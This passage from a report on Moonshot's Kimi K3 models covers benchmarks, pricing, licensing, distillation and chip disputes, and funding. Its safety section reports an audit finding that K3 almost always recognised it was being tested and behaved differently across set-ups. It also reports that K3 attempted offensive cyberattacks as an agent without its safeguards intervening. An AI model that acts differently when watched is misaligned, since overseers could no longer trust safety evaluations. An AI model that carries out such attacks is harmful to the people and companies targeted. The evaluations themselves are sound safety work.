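| SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
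| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| AutomationBench (business software) | 30.8 | 29.1 | 29.7 |

K3 did best on long tasks with tools and worst on difficult science. It led on only two of the nine programming tests in the full list, and one of those leads, on SWE-Marathon, is doubtful. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in 35 per cent of the tasks in that test and passed work to another model, which Moonshot says may have lowered Fable 5's score.

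For most of these tests, Moonshot also ran K3 in its own coding agent and rival models in other agents. The agent supplies the instructions and tools, so it can affect the score. The choice of agent made little difference on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.3 on the official leaderboard with a different agent.

### Wrong answers and slow ones

K3 guesses more than K2.6 when it doesn't know something. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, the share of correct answers rose from 33 to 46 per cent, but the "hallucination rate" rose from 39 to 51 per cent. This rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

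- K2.6 failed to answer 67 per cent of the questions correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 39 per cent of these, or about 26 per cent of all questions.
- K3 failed on 54 per cent and gave a wrong answer to 51 per cent of these, or about 28 per cent of all questions.

K3 answers many more questions correctly than K2.6, but it also gives slightly more wrong answers because it is less likely to decline to answer. This is a drawback for users who can't check the answers.

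K3 needed about 132 million output tokens, including reasoning, to complete the Intelligence Index. That was 21 per cent fewer than K2.6 needed, but the median for other models was about 63 million, according to the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Taboga also reports that K3 produced 32.9 tokens a second, compared with 68.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.4 for Fable 5. At these speeds, 10,000 tokens take K3 about five minutes and Fable 5 a little over two.

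*Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports a speed of 62 tokens a second, almost twice Taboga's figure. Speed depends on the servers and how busy they are as well as on the model, so the two figures may differ because they were measured on different days.

### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens for K3, or $0.30 for cached input, and $15 per million output tokens. K2.6 had cost $4 per million output tokens, so K3 was expensive by Moonshot's standards, though still cheaper than the best American models.

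The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so Taboga compared the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index with each model.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
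| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's tokens cost 30 per cent as much as Fable 5's, but K3 used more of them. Its bill was $2,437, which was 57 per cent less than Fable 5's $5,631. If both models had used the same number of tokens, K3's bill would have been about $1,689, or 70 per cent less.

Most of the cost of running K3 on the index was for output. At $15 per million, the 132 million output tokens cost $1,980, which leaves about $460 for input.

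When a model works as an agent, input can cost more than output. Artificial Analysis also tested K3 on AA-Briefcase, where a model works through large collections of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. It reported on 21 July that K3 came second to Fable 5, but that a task cost $10.57 on average and took 56 minutes, about two and a half times as long as with Fable 5. K3 wrote 120,000 tokens per task, which cost only $1.80 at the list price, so input must have accounted for nearly all the rest.

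An agent uses so much input because it reprocesses its whole context at every step. Suppose it takes 80 steps and adds 5,000 tokens to the context each time. The input grows from 5,000 tokens at the first step to 400,000 at the last, for a total of 16.2 million over all 80 steps. Even at the cached price, this costs nearly $5. K3 took 83 steps per task on average, Fable 5 took 67 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 50. As a result, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 on these tasks, although each of its tokens was 40 per cent cheaper.

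Taboga concludes that K3 was "a near-frontier model priced like one". That is fair for an average across many tests, but a company choosing a model would have to measure the cost on its own tasks. GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5 were faster and much cheaper than K3, so K3 was a bargain only for customers who needed its extra ability.

### Tests of misuse and safety

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined K3 together before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

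ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and earns partial credit for progress towards one. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

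In the other test, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would usually be harder to attack.

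The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The gap between K3 and its American rivals may therefore be smaller for an ordinary attacker than it was in the tests.

The security company Irregular later ran the published weights on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 performed strongly on self-contained technical tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

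K3 looks safer in ordinary conversation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a rival family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, compared chat safety across several models. K3 scored 0.975 out of 1 for staying safe over several turns of conversation, slightly above K2-Horizon's 0.970. It also did better on cyber and privacy questions and refused fewer harmless requests. This is consistent with the institutes' finding, because a model that refuses a dangerous question in a chat can still carry out an attack as an agent.

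Code that K3 writes for honest users can be unsafe too. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) describes a task in which K3 had to rebuild the part of a program that imports settings from uploaded files. Its code passed all 14 functional tests, but it read the files with a default setting that an attacker could exploit, because it lets a file tell the program which software components to create. Two other Chinese models, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, made the same mistake. This single example doesn't show how often K3 writes insecure code.

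Good results in safety tests of K3 offer only limited reassurance, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. A small independent audit by Anzen Research found that K3 almost always recognised that it was being tested. Its scores for misaligned behaviour and persuasion also differed several-fold between two set-ups.

### The Kimi K3 License

Moonshot wrote a new licence for K3, the Kimi K3 License, which covers both the code and the weights. The Next Web had expected a modified MIT licence, like K2's. Willison, who quotes the new licence's main condition, notes that Moonshot has dropped the "modified MIT" label.

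The condition applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, which sells access to models. If the company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it makes commercial use of K3 or any model it derives from K3.

Revenue from all sources counts. A hosting company with sales of $25 million needs an agreement even if only $100,000 of that comes from K3, while one with sales of $15 million doesn't. The condition doesn't apply to a bank that runs K3 on its own computers for its staff, because the bank isn't selling access to a model.

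K2's licence was much milder. It required large companies only to display the model's name, and its revenue threshold was $20 million a month, twelve times K3's. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls K3's threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

The licence gives Moonshot a way to earn money when other companies run K3 on their servers, which it lacked with K2. It may also have kept prices up. When DeepSeek released R1, any company with enough chips could offer the model and compete on price. Most of the first seven providers of K3 charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot, though this may also be because K3's size makes it expensive to run. By late October Amazon was offering K3 through Bedrock, its service for renting models, according to the magazine China Entrepreneur (中国企业家). Amazon is far above the threshold, so it would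 have needed an agreement under the licence.

### The market reaction

Share prices fell sharply on 17 July. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, lost 7 per cent although it had just reported a 77 per cent rise in quarterly operating profit. Many commentators compared the day with the sell-off over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Taboga compared price changes in the two episodes, measuring each from the close on the first day to the close on the last.

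| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (American semiconductor index) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |

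The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost most. Taboga attributes the difference to what investors learned from each model. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI's comparable o1-preview cost $60, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. If good models were that cheap to make and run, the world might need fewer chips, so Nvidia's shares fell. K3 was only about half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot made no similar claim about training costs. Taboga argues that investors therefore learned of one more supplier of excellent models at roughly the existing price, which was bad news mainly for companies selling similar products.

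Zhipu fits this well, because its GLM-5.2 had been the leading open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models but lost little. Taboga argues that they can make money from models through their other businesses, such as cloud computing and apps, whoever's model is best. (Both are also investors in Moonshot.)

Zhipu and MiniMax had the largest losses in the table, but they went public only in January 2026, so there is no 2025 reaction to R1 to compare those losses with. Alphabet and Meta, which have plenty of other business, did worse in the second episode than in the first.

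Taboga doesn't claim that K3 caused any of these falls. At the time, companies were reporting their quarterly results, investors were already marking down semiconductor shares, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Some of this news may have made the falls larger, and some may have offset part of K3's effect, so that effect could be smaller or larger than the figures.

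Events after R1 are another reason not to read too much into a few days of trading. The fear that cheap models would reduce demand for chips did not come true. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period a year later.

K3 was near the top only briefly. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the Intelligence Index.

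### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The model is K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 44 for K3 on the same version. K3's earlier score of 57 came from an older version, before Artificial Analysis changed the index. According to China Entrepreneur, K3.1 Pro came fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a Meta model that developers could not yet use through an API. Willison had placed only Opus 5.5 ahead of it, which would be consistent with that ranking if he counted one model per company and left out Meta's.

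The improvement was very uneven. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, compares the two models on Artificial Analysis's tests:

- On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works with typed commands, the score rose from 13 to 67 per cent.
- On AutomationBench-AA, which tests work with business software, it rose from 58 to 73 per cent.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 47 to 52 per cent.
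- On CritPt, it rose from 23 to 25 per cent.

Reinforcement learning had made the model far better at carrying out tasks, but only a little better at hard science. Moonshot's own figures show the same weakness. K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Moonshot cut the price by a third, to $2 for input and $10 for output. But China Entrepreneur reports that K3.1 Pro used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as K3 for the same task. At two thirds of the price per token, the task would cost 7 to 60 per cent more than before.

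Subscribers noticed quickly, because their plans limit usage over five hours and over a week. When one asked the model to review the structure of a software project, it started five sub-agents and used up the five-hour allowance in less than twenty minutes. Another developer sent only a greeting and saw the counter reach 42,000 tokens, according to TMTPost. On 26 October Moonshot apologised, gave subscribers back a quarter of their monthly allowance and said it was reducing unnecessary sub-agents and overlong output.

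#### Limits on cyberattack ability

Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks by removing security-related data from parts of its training, including reinforcement learning, while keeping general programming tasks. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, and a comparable version without these limits scored 90.5 per cent.

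The limits made K3.1 Pro weaker than it could have been, but it is still much stronger than K3. It scored 95 per cent on CyberGym-E2E-AA, an outside security test, compared with 58 per cent for K3, and 64 on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, compared with 41. This is probably partly because Moonshot kept the model's general programming skills, and finding a flaw in a program requires many of the same skills as repairing one. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could try to train the missing skills back in.

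#### The paid-influencer allegations

On 24 October an X user called Elshayib alleged that Moonshot was paying foreign influencers to promote Kimi and asking them not to label the posts as paid partnerships. Moonshot had not replied by 30 October, according to China Entrepreneur. The allegation is a reason to be careful with enthusiastic social media posts about the model, but it has no bearing on the outside test scores.

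### About three months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated on 3 December 2026 that K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by 93 days. The estimate used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368.

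The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Measured when the weights were released, Moonshot's lag fell from 95 days for K3 in July to 64 days for K3.1 Pro on 4 November. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, estimated a somewhat longer lag. Based on the length of tasks that models can complete, it put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Raschka's figure excludes unreleased models, so Moonshot may be further behind the best models inside American laboratories than behind those the public can use.

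## The disputes over Claude's outputs and Nvidia chips

Anthropic and the US government offer two explanations for how Moonshot got so close to the best closed models. They say the company trained Kimi on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models and used Nvidia chips that US export rules are meant to keep from Chinese companies. Moonshot disputes part of this and has not responded to much of it.

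### The charge of February 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, citing national security. Chinese customers can still reach the model through resellers, who open many accounts under false identities and pass requests on. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using such services to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them.

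The headline figures of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts are totals for all three companies. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer to it. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges, about a fifth of the total, and "hundreds" of accounts to Moonshot. It attributed the most exchanges, 13 million, to MiniMax.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot's requests concentrated on programming, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer and interpreting images, and Moonshot later tried to recover Claude's reasoning. Reasoning is especially useful for training because a student model can learn how to multiply 17 by 24 from the written steps more easily than from the answer, 408, alone.

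Anthropic based its attribution on metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, which it said matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the metadata, so outsiders cannot check the match.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the charge. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, described it as part of a long debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude in secret, through fraudulent accounts and against its terms of service, but not to distillation itself.

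### The White House and Claude Fable 5

On 22 July, six days after K3 launched, President Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Kratsios presented no evidence that outputs from Fable 5 had gone into K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

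A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the charge on X the next day. He wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026) quotes the post in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Anthropic had in fact launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3. That is still very little time to pre-train a model of K3's size, but a developer can train it on another model's answers later, in post-training. Xian's joke also doesn't cover older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for much longer.

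Shen reports that other AI specialists called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that copyright does not protect a model's output. This is a good objection to Kratsios's use of the word "stealing", but not to the complaint about fraudulent accounts, because opening an account under a false identity breaks Anthropic's terms regardless of who owns the output.

### Claude's answers under Kimi's name

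Anthropic made a more serious charge on 10 September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It said that Moonshot had forwarded Kimi users' requests to Claude without telling the users, then displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges, extracted Claude's reasoning from them and used it to train its own models.

Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, and that most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is an average of about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, so a single account would not have stood out by its volume.

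Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot. The 300,000 forwarded requests are just over 1 per cent of these, and Anthropic does not say how many of the others came from Kimi users. The 5,380 accounts relate only to the ten-day episode. The table separates Moonshot's exchanges from the totals, using the sum for September from Stan (2026), *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*.

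| Anthropic's report | Moonshot | All companies named |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | over 3.4 million | over 16 million (three companies) |
| September 2026 | over 23 million | about 190 million (seven companies) |

Most of the September total, over 151 million exchanges, belongs to Alibaba, one of Moonshot's investors.

The September report offers little support for Kratsios's claim about Fable 5. Anthropic writes that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it describes attempts to distill Fable only by Z.ai. It says Moonshot sent the "vast majority" of the forwarded requests to Claude Opus, an older and weaker line of models.

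Anthropic also described some of the data that had reached it this way. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes is likely affiliated with the Chinese army, had submitted surveillance data about one person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a large state-owned company had revealed internal code and working login details from several major Chinese companies.

### Beijing's reply and the regulator's inquiry

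Beijing has called charges of distillation "groundless". On 8 September, American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting information from American models on a large scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied the next day that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance and open cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making false accusations, according to the Chinese service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik. She spoke a day before Anthropic published its report, so she was not responding to the claim that Kimi users' data had gone to an American company.

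The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, responded to that claim. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. It had summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report, but soon focused on those two because of the examples Anthropic had given. It sent staff to their offices to question executives and employees about how serious the leaks were. Officials feared that military, police and business data had reached an American company in breach of Chinese data-security rules.

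This would explain why Alibaba was not the focus, even though its campaign was more than six times as large as Moonshot's by Anthropic's count. Anthropic accused Alibaba of harvesting Claude's reasoning, but not of forwarding its own customers' conversations.

The inquiry does not confirm Anthropic's account, since a regulator would want to check such a report even if it had doubts. But the Chinese officials can question Moonshot's staff in person, which the American accusers cannot do, and can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court. When Stan wrote about the inquiry on 22 September, the regulator had not decided on a penalty and neither company had commented publicly. No outcome appears to have become public by early December 2026.

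### How much could distillation explain?

Anthropic argued in February that the rapid progress of these Chinese companies depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic competes with Moonshot for customers and supports export controls, which look less effective if Chinese developers are catching up on their own. These interests are a reason to judge the traffic figures separately from the claim about what the traffic achieved, though they don't make the figures wrong.

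The collected text is small compared with a model's pre-training data. If Claude's answers averaged 2,000 tokens, a figure assumed only to show scale, 23 million of them would contain 46 billion tokens. K2 was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 340 times as many. Claude's answers therefore cannot have replaced pre-training, which gives a model most of its knowledge.

They could matter much more in post-training, where a small amount of good text can have a large effect. DeepSeek's paper on R1 (2025) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version trained through large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while the version trained on about 800,000 examples, prepared mainly with R1, scored 72.6. Moonshot allegedly collected almost 30 times as many exchanges. Anthropic also says its own research found significant gains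 from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but the report gives no figures for them.

Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley got a less favourable result in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The models they trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style and at first impressed human raters, but improved little on tasks that those answers did not cover. The researchers concluded that developers would do better to improve the underlying model.

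The two results are compatible. Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters, mostly on finished answers, while DeepSeek trained Qwen on long worked solutions. This difference is why access to Claude's reasoning matters so much in Anthropic's charge. Neither experiment closely matches K3's situation. Qwen was learning from a far larger model, while K3 was already very large and had its own reinforcement learning, so it probably had less to gain.

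Distillation also cannot explain K3's design. Claude's answers do not reveal how Claude is built, and Moonshot had published Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals before it released K3. Claude's answers would also have contributed little to the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot reports for K3, because that gain depends mainly on the design and the pre-training data.

Anthropic says Moonshot targeted Claude's ability to use tools. K3 is strong at long tasks with tools, but Moonshot's own reinforcement learning would also produce that strength, so it doesn't settle the dispute over Claude's outputs.

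The dates fit K3.1 Pro better than K3. Moonshot could have used exchanges from May to July 2026 only in the last stages of K3's training, and some would have come too late even for that. It could have used all of them in the extra post-training that produced K3.1 Pro. Anthropic names the Qwen models that it says benefited from Alibaba's campaign, but it names no Kimi model.

On this evidence, distillation may have made Kimi models noticeably better at carrying out tasks while contributing very little to their general knowledge or design. A more exact estimate would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only Moonshot could do.

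Anthropic also argued that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so export controls would limit it. But training directly on Claude's answers takes few chips. Training a model of K3's size on 46 billion tokens would take 6 × 104.2 billion × 46 billion, or about 3 × 10²², operations. At the chip speed used above for K3's pre-training, that is roughly 20,000 chip-hours, or less than four days on 256 chips. Reinforcement learning on tasks written by Claude would take more computation.

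### Moonshot's chips and the export rules

Moonshot has named only older chips in its papers. It ran Kimi on Nvidia A800s and H800s, and trained K2 on H800s, according to its technical report on the model. Nvidia made both chips for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips to comply with the American rules of 2022. The United States restricted them too in October 2023, but companies could keep using those they had already bought. Moonshot has described K3's training software in detail but has not given a full account of the hardware.

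By mid-2026, whether a Chinese company could lawfully use a newer chip depended on the type, the location and the owner:

- The H200 is faster than the H800 at moving data and has more memory. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell it to China case by case, where it had previously presumed a refusal.
- Blackwell is the generation after the H200 and includes the B300. Nobody may sell these chips to China without an American licence.
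- A company with its headquarters in China also needs a licence to receive such chips in another country. It could generally rent time on chips that a foreign company owned abroad, because the rules mainly govern the delivery of chips and not their use over the internet.

On 31 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Alibaba Cloud was giving Moonshot access to about 20,000 H200s, and that Moonshot could also use Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. Alibaba denied the report. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter, according to 新浪网's *据报获月之暗面算力大单！阿里巴巴大涨超7%* (2026), which describes an agreement for computing power. Alibaba's shares rose 7 per cent on the report in early trading in Hong Kong on 3 August.

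Such a cluster would be large enough to train K3. The rough estimate above for K3's pre-training was 6.7 million chip-hours, which 20,000 chips could supply in two weeks, or in ten weeks if the true figure were five times as high. But an agreement reported two weeks after K3's release doesn't show which chips Moonshot used to train it. Moonshot was also short of chips to run the model for its users.

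If the report is right, the use of the H200s was lawful only if they had reached China under a licence. The legality of using the Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia would depend on who owned them. Kratsios's charge that Moonshot had obtained restricted chips abroad could therefore describe an illegal purchase or, more loosely, a rental the rules allowed.

In July, a spokesperson told Schwartz of The Information that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. The department can put a company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling it American technology.

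### The B300 documents

In November, Bloomberg reported on financing documents, which Stan (2026) summarises in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Bloomberg estimated that this was about four and a half times the American rate.

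The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show where that company got them. To pay for them, Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank, with the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.

Moonshot disputes the documents. It said it had no business relationship with the owner of the servers and had not taken part in or approved the financing. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers, and Super Micro said it did no business with them. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

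After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have corrected an error or tried to hide a real contract. Lingmeixin had a reason to exaggerate, since a contract with a well-known customer makes it easier to get a loan. Moonshot's denial, as Stan reports it, would also not rule out renting the chips through a third company. If the chips entered China illegally, Moonshot would break American rules by using them only if it knew they had.

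The servers described in the documents could not have been used to train K3, which came out a month before the alleged deal. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 32 of them would have about 256 chips, far too few to pre-train such a large model in a reasonable time. That would be enough for one of Moonshot's reinforcement-learning experiments, and the chips could have helped with K3.1 Pro.

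## Who owns Moonshot: funding, the investors' dispute and the planned listing

Moonshot pays for its chips mainly with investors' money. It had raised roughly $9 billion by the end of July 2026, more than four fifths of it since December 2025.

A company can quote its valuation before a new investment (pre-money) or after it (post-money). The post-money valuation includes the new investment. In July 2026, investors valued Moonshot at $31.5 billion pre-money and put in $3.5 billion, which made its post-money valuation $35 billion. They received 10 per cent of the company (3.5 ÷ 35). News reports often give a valuation without specifying which kind it is.

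| Date | New money | Valuation | Before or after the new money | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $60 million | $300 million | not stated | – |
| February 2024 | about $1 billion | $2.5 billion | probably after | Alibaba (lead) |
| August 2024 | $300 million | $3.3 billion | not stated | Tencent, Gaorong |
| December 2025 | $500 million (confirmed) | $4.3 billion | after | IDG Capital (lead), Alibaba, Tencent |
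| February 2026 | over $700 million | $10–12 billion | not stated | Alibaba, Tencent, 5Y Capital, Gaorong |
| March 2026 | up to $1 billion sought | $18 billion | not stated | – |
| May 2026 | about $2 billion | over $20 billion | after | Meituan's fund Longzhu (lead), China Mobile, Tsinghua Capital |
| July 2026 | over $3.5 billion | $35 billion | after | National AI Industry Investment Fund (among the leads) |
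| By October 2026 | unknown | about $50 billion | before, when the round opened | – |

Yang confirmed the $500 million in an internal letter dated 31 December 2025, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026). The other figures in the table come from press reports, including the round's $4.3 billion valuation, which TMTPost's *China's Kimi Completes $500 Mln Funding Round* (2025) also reported. IDG Capital supplied $150 million of the round, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

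The size of the first round is the least certain. 红星资本局's *月之暗面已完成IPO前最后一轮融资，正推进明年第一季度赴港上市* (2026) puts it at nearly 2 billion yuan, or about $290 million, almost five times the $60 million in the table. The larger figure may confuse the money raised with the company's reported valuation, which was $300 million. But Yang had calculated that he needed at least $100 million within a few months, and $60 million would have left him well short.

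红星资本局 also counts six completed rounds in 2026, which is probably one too many. It lists a June round that valued the company at $31.5 billion before the new money and a July round that brought the valuation to $35 billion. The $3.5 billion raised in July equals the difference, so the two entries look like the start and end of one round. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* describes them as one round.

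Moonshot had hoped for $1 billion to $2 billion in that round. 经济参考报's *月之暗面完成超35亿美元融资* (2026) reported that the company closed it early because of demand and brought forward the next one, planned for August. The valuation in the headline of ChinaTechNews's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) is in Singapore dollars, and the article itself gives the usual US$35 billion.

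China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported in September that Moonshot had raised over $5.5 billion across all its funding rounds. But DoNews, a Chinese technology site, had already reported a total of 37.6 billion yuan, about the same amount, in May. The September figure therefore probably leaves out the July round, which would bring the total to about $9 billion.

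In mid-2026 Moonshot warned that it had authorised nobody else to raise money or sell shares on its behalf, and that existing shareholders needed its approval to sell. People trying to resell Moonshot shares gain from talk of a rising valuation, which is another reason to be cautious about figures from unnamed sources.

### Alibaba's stake

Alibaba invested about $800 million in Moonshot in 2024 and acquired about 36 per cent of the company. Moonshot's $2.5 billion valuation probably includes the new money, in which case $800 million would buy 32 per cent. If $2.5 billion were the value before a $1 billion round, the same investment would buy only 23 per cent. Alibaba may have bought some of its shares at a lower price, which could explain why it acquired more than 32 per cent.

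Press reports say that Alibaba paid part of the $800 million as credits for its cloud-computing service, but how much is uncertain. If it was half, Moonshot received $400 million in cash and $400 million in credits that it could spend only at Alibaba. The credits were useful because Moonshot needed computing power, but they were worth less than cash because it might have found cheaper computing elsewhere. Part of Alibaba's investment would also have come back to it as cloud revenue.

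### The claim by Recurrent AI's investors

Five investors in Recurrent AI, Yang's first company, began arbitration in Hong Kong in late 2024. Caixin Global names GSR Ventures, 5Y Capital and Boyu Capital among them. The investors alleged that Yang and Zhang Yutao had started raising money for Moonshot before getting the waivers they needed from Recurrent AI's investors.

Investors in a start-up often have a contractual right to stop its founders from leaving to build another company, and a waiver is an agreement not to use that right. It matters whether Yang started fundraising before he had the waivers, because investors who have not yet signed can demand something in return, such as shares in the new company. Yang has said he started fundraising in February 2023. The dates of the waivers would show whether he broke the agreements, but arbitration is private and the dates are not public.

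Recurrent AI received a stake in Moonshot, so its investors already own a little of the company indirectly. The size of the stake is not public. One per cent of Moonshot was worth $3 million at the first reported valuation and would be worth $500 million at the latest.

Accounts of the outcome conflict. The Telegraph has reported a settlement, while Caixin Global wrote in the summer of 2026 that negotiations over equity were continuing. They could both be right if the parties had agreed to end the arbitration but not who would get which shares. Some of the five may also have settled before others. *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (李, 2026) reports that 5Y Capital took part in Moonshot's February 2026 funding round, which it is unlikely to have done during a bitter dispute with the company's founder. Moonshot would normally have to disclose an unresolved claim this important in its listing prospectus.

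### How much of the company is Yang's?

Corporate filings show that Yang owns about 51.8 per cent of Moonshot's "domestic entity", according to Caixin Global. This makes him its largest shareholder, but the figure probably overstates his share of the company's value.

Like many Chinese start-ups, Moonshot was set up with a holding company outside China. China restricts foreign ownership in parts of the internet industry, so foreign funds buy shares in the holding company instead. The holding company controls the Chinese business, often through contracts that transfer the profits to it. The founders can remain the registered owners of the Chinese company even though most of its value belongs to the holding company's shareholders.

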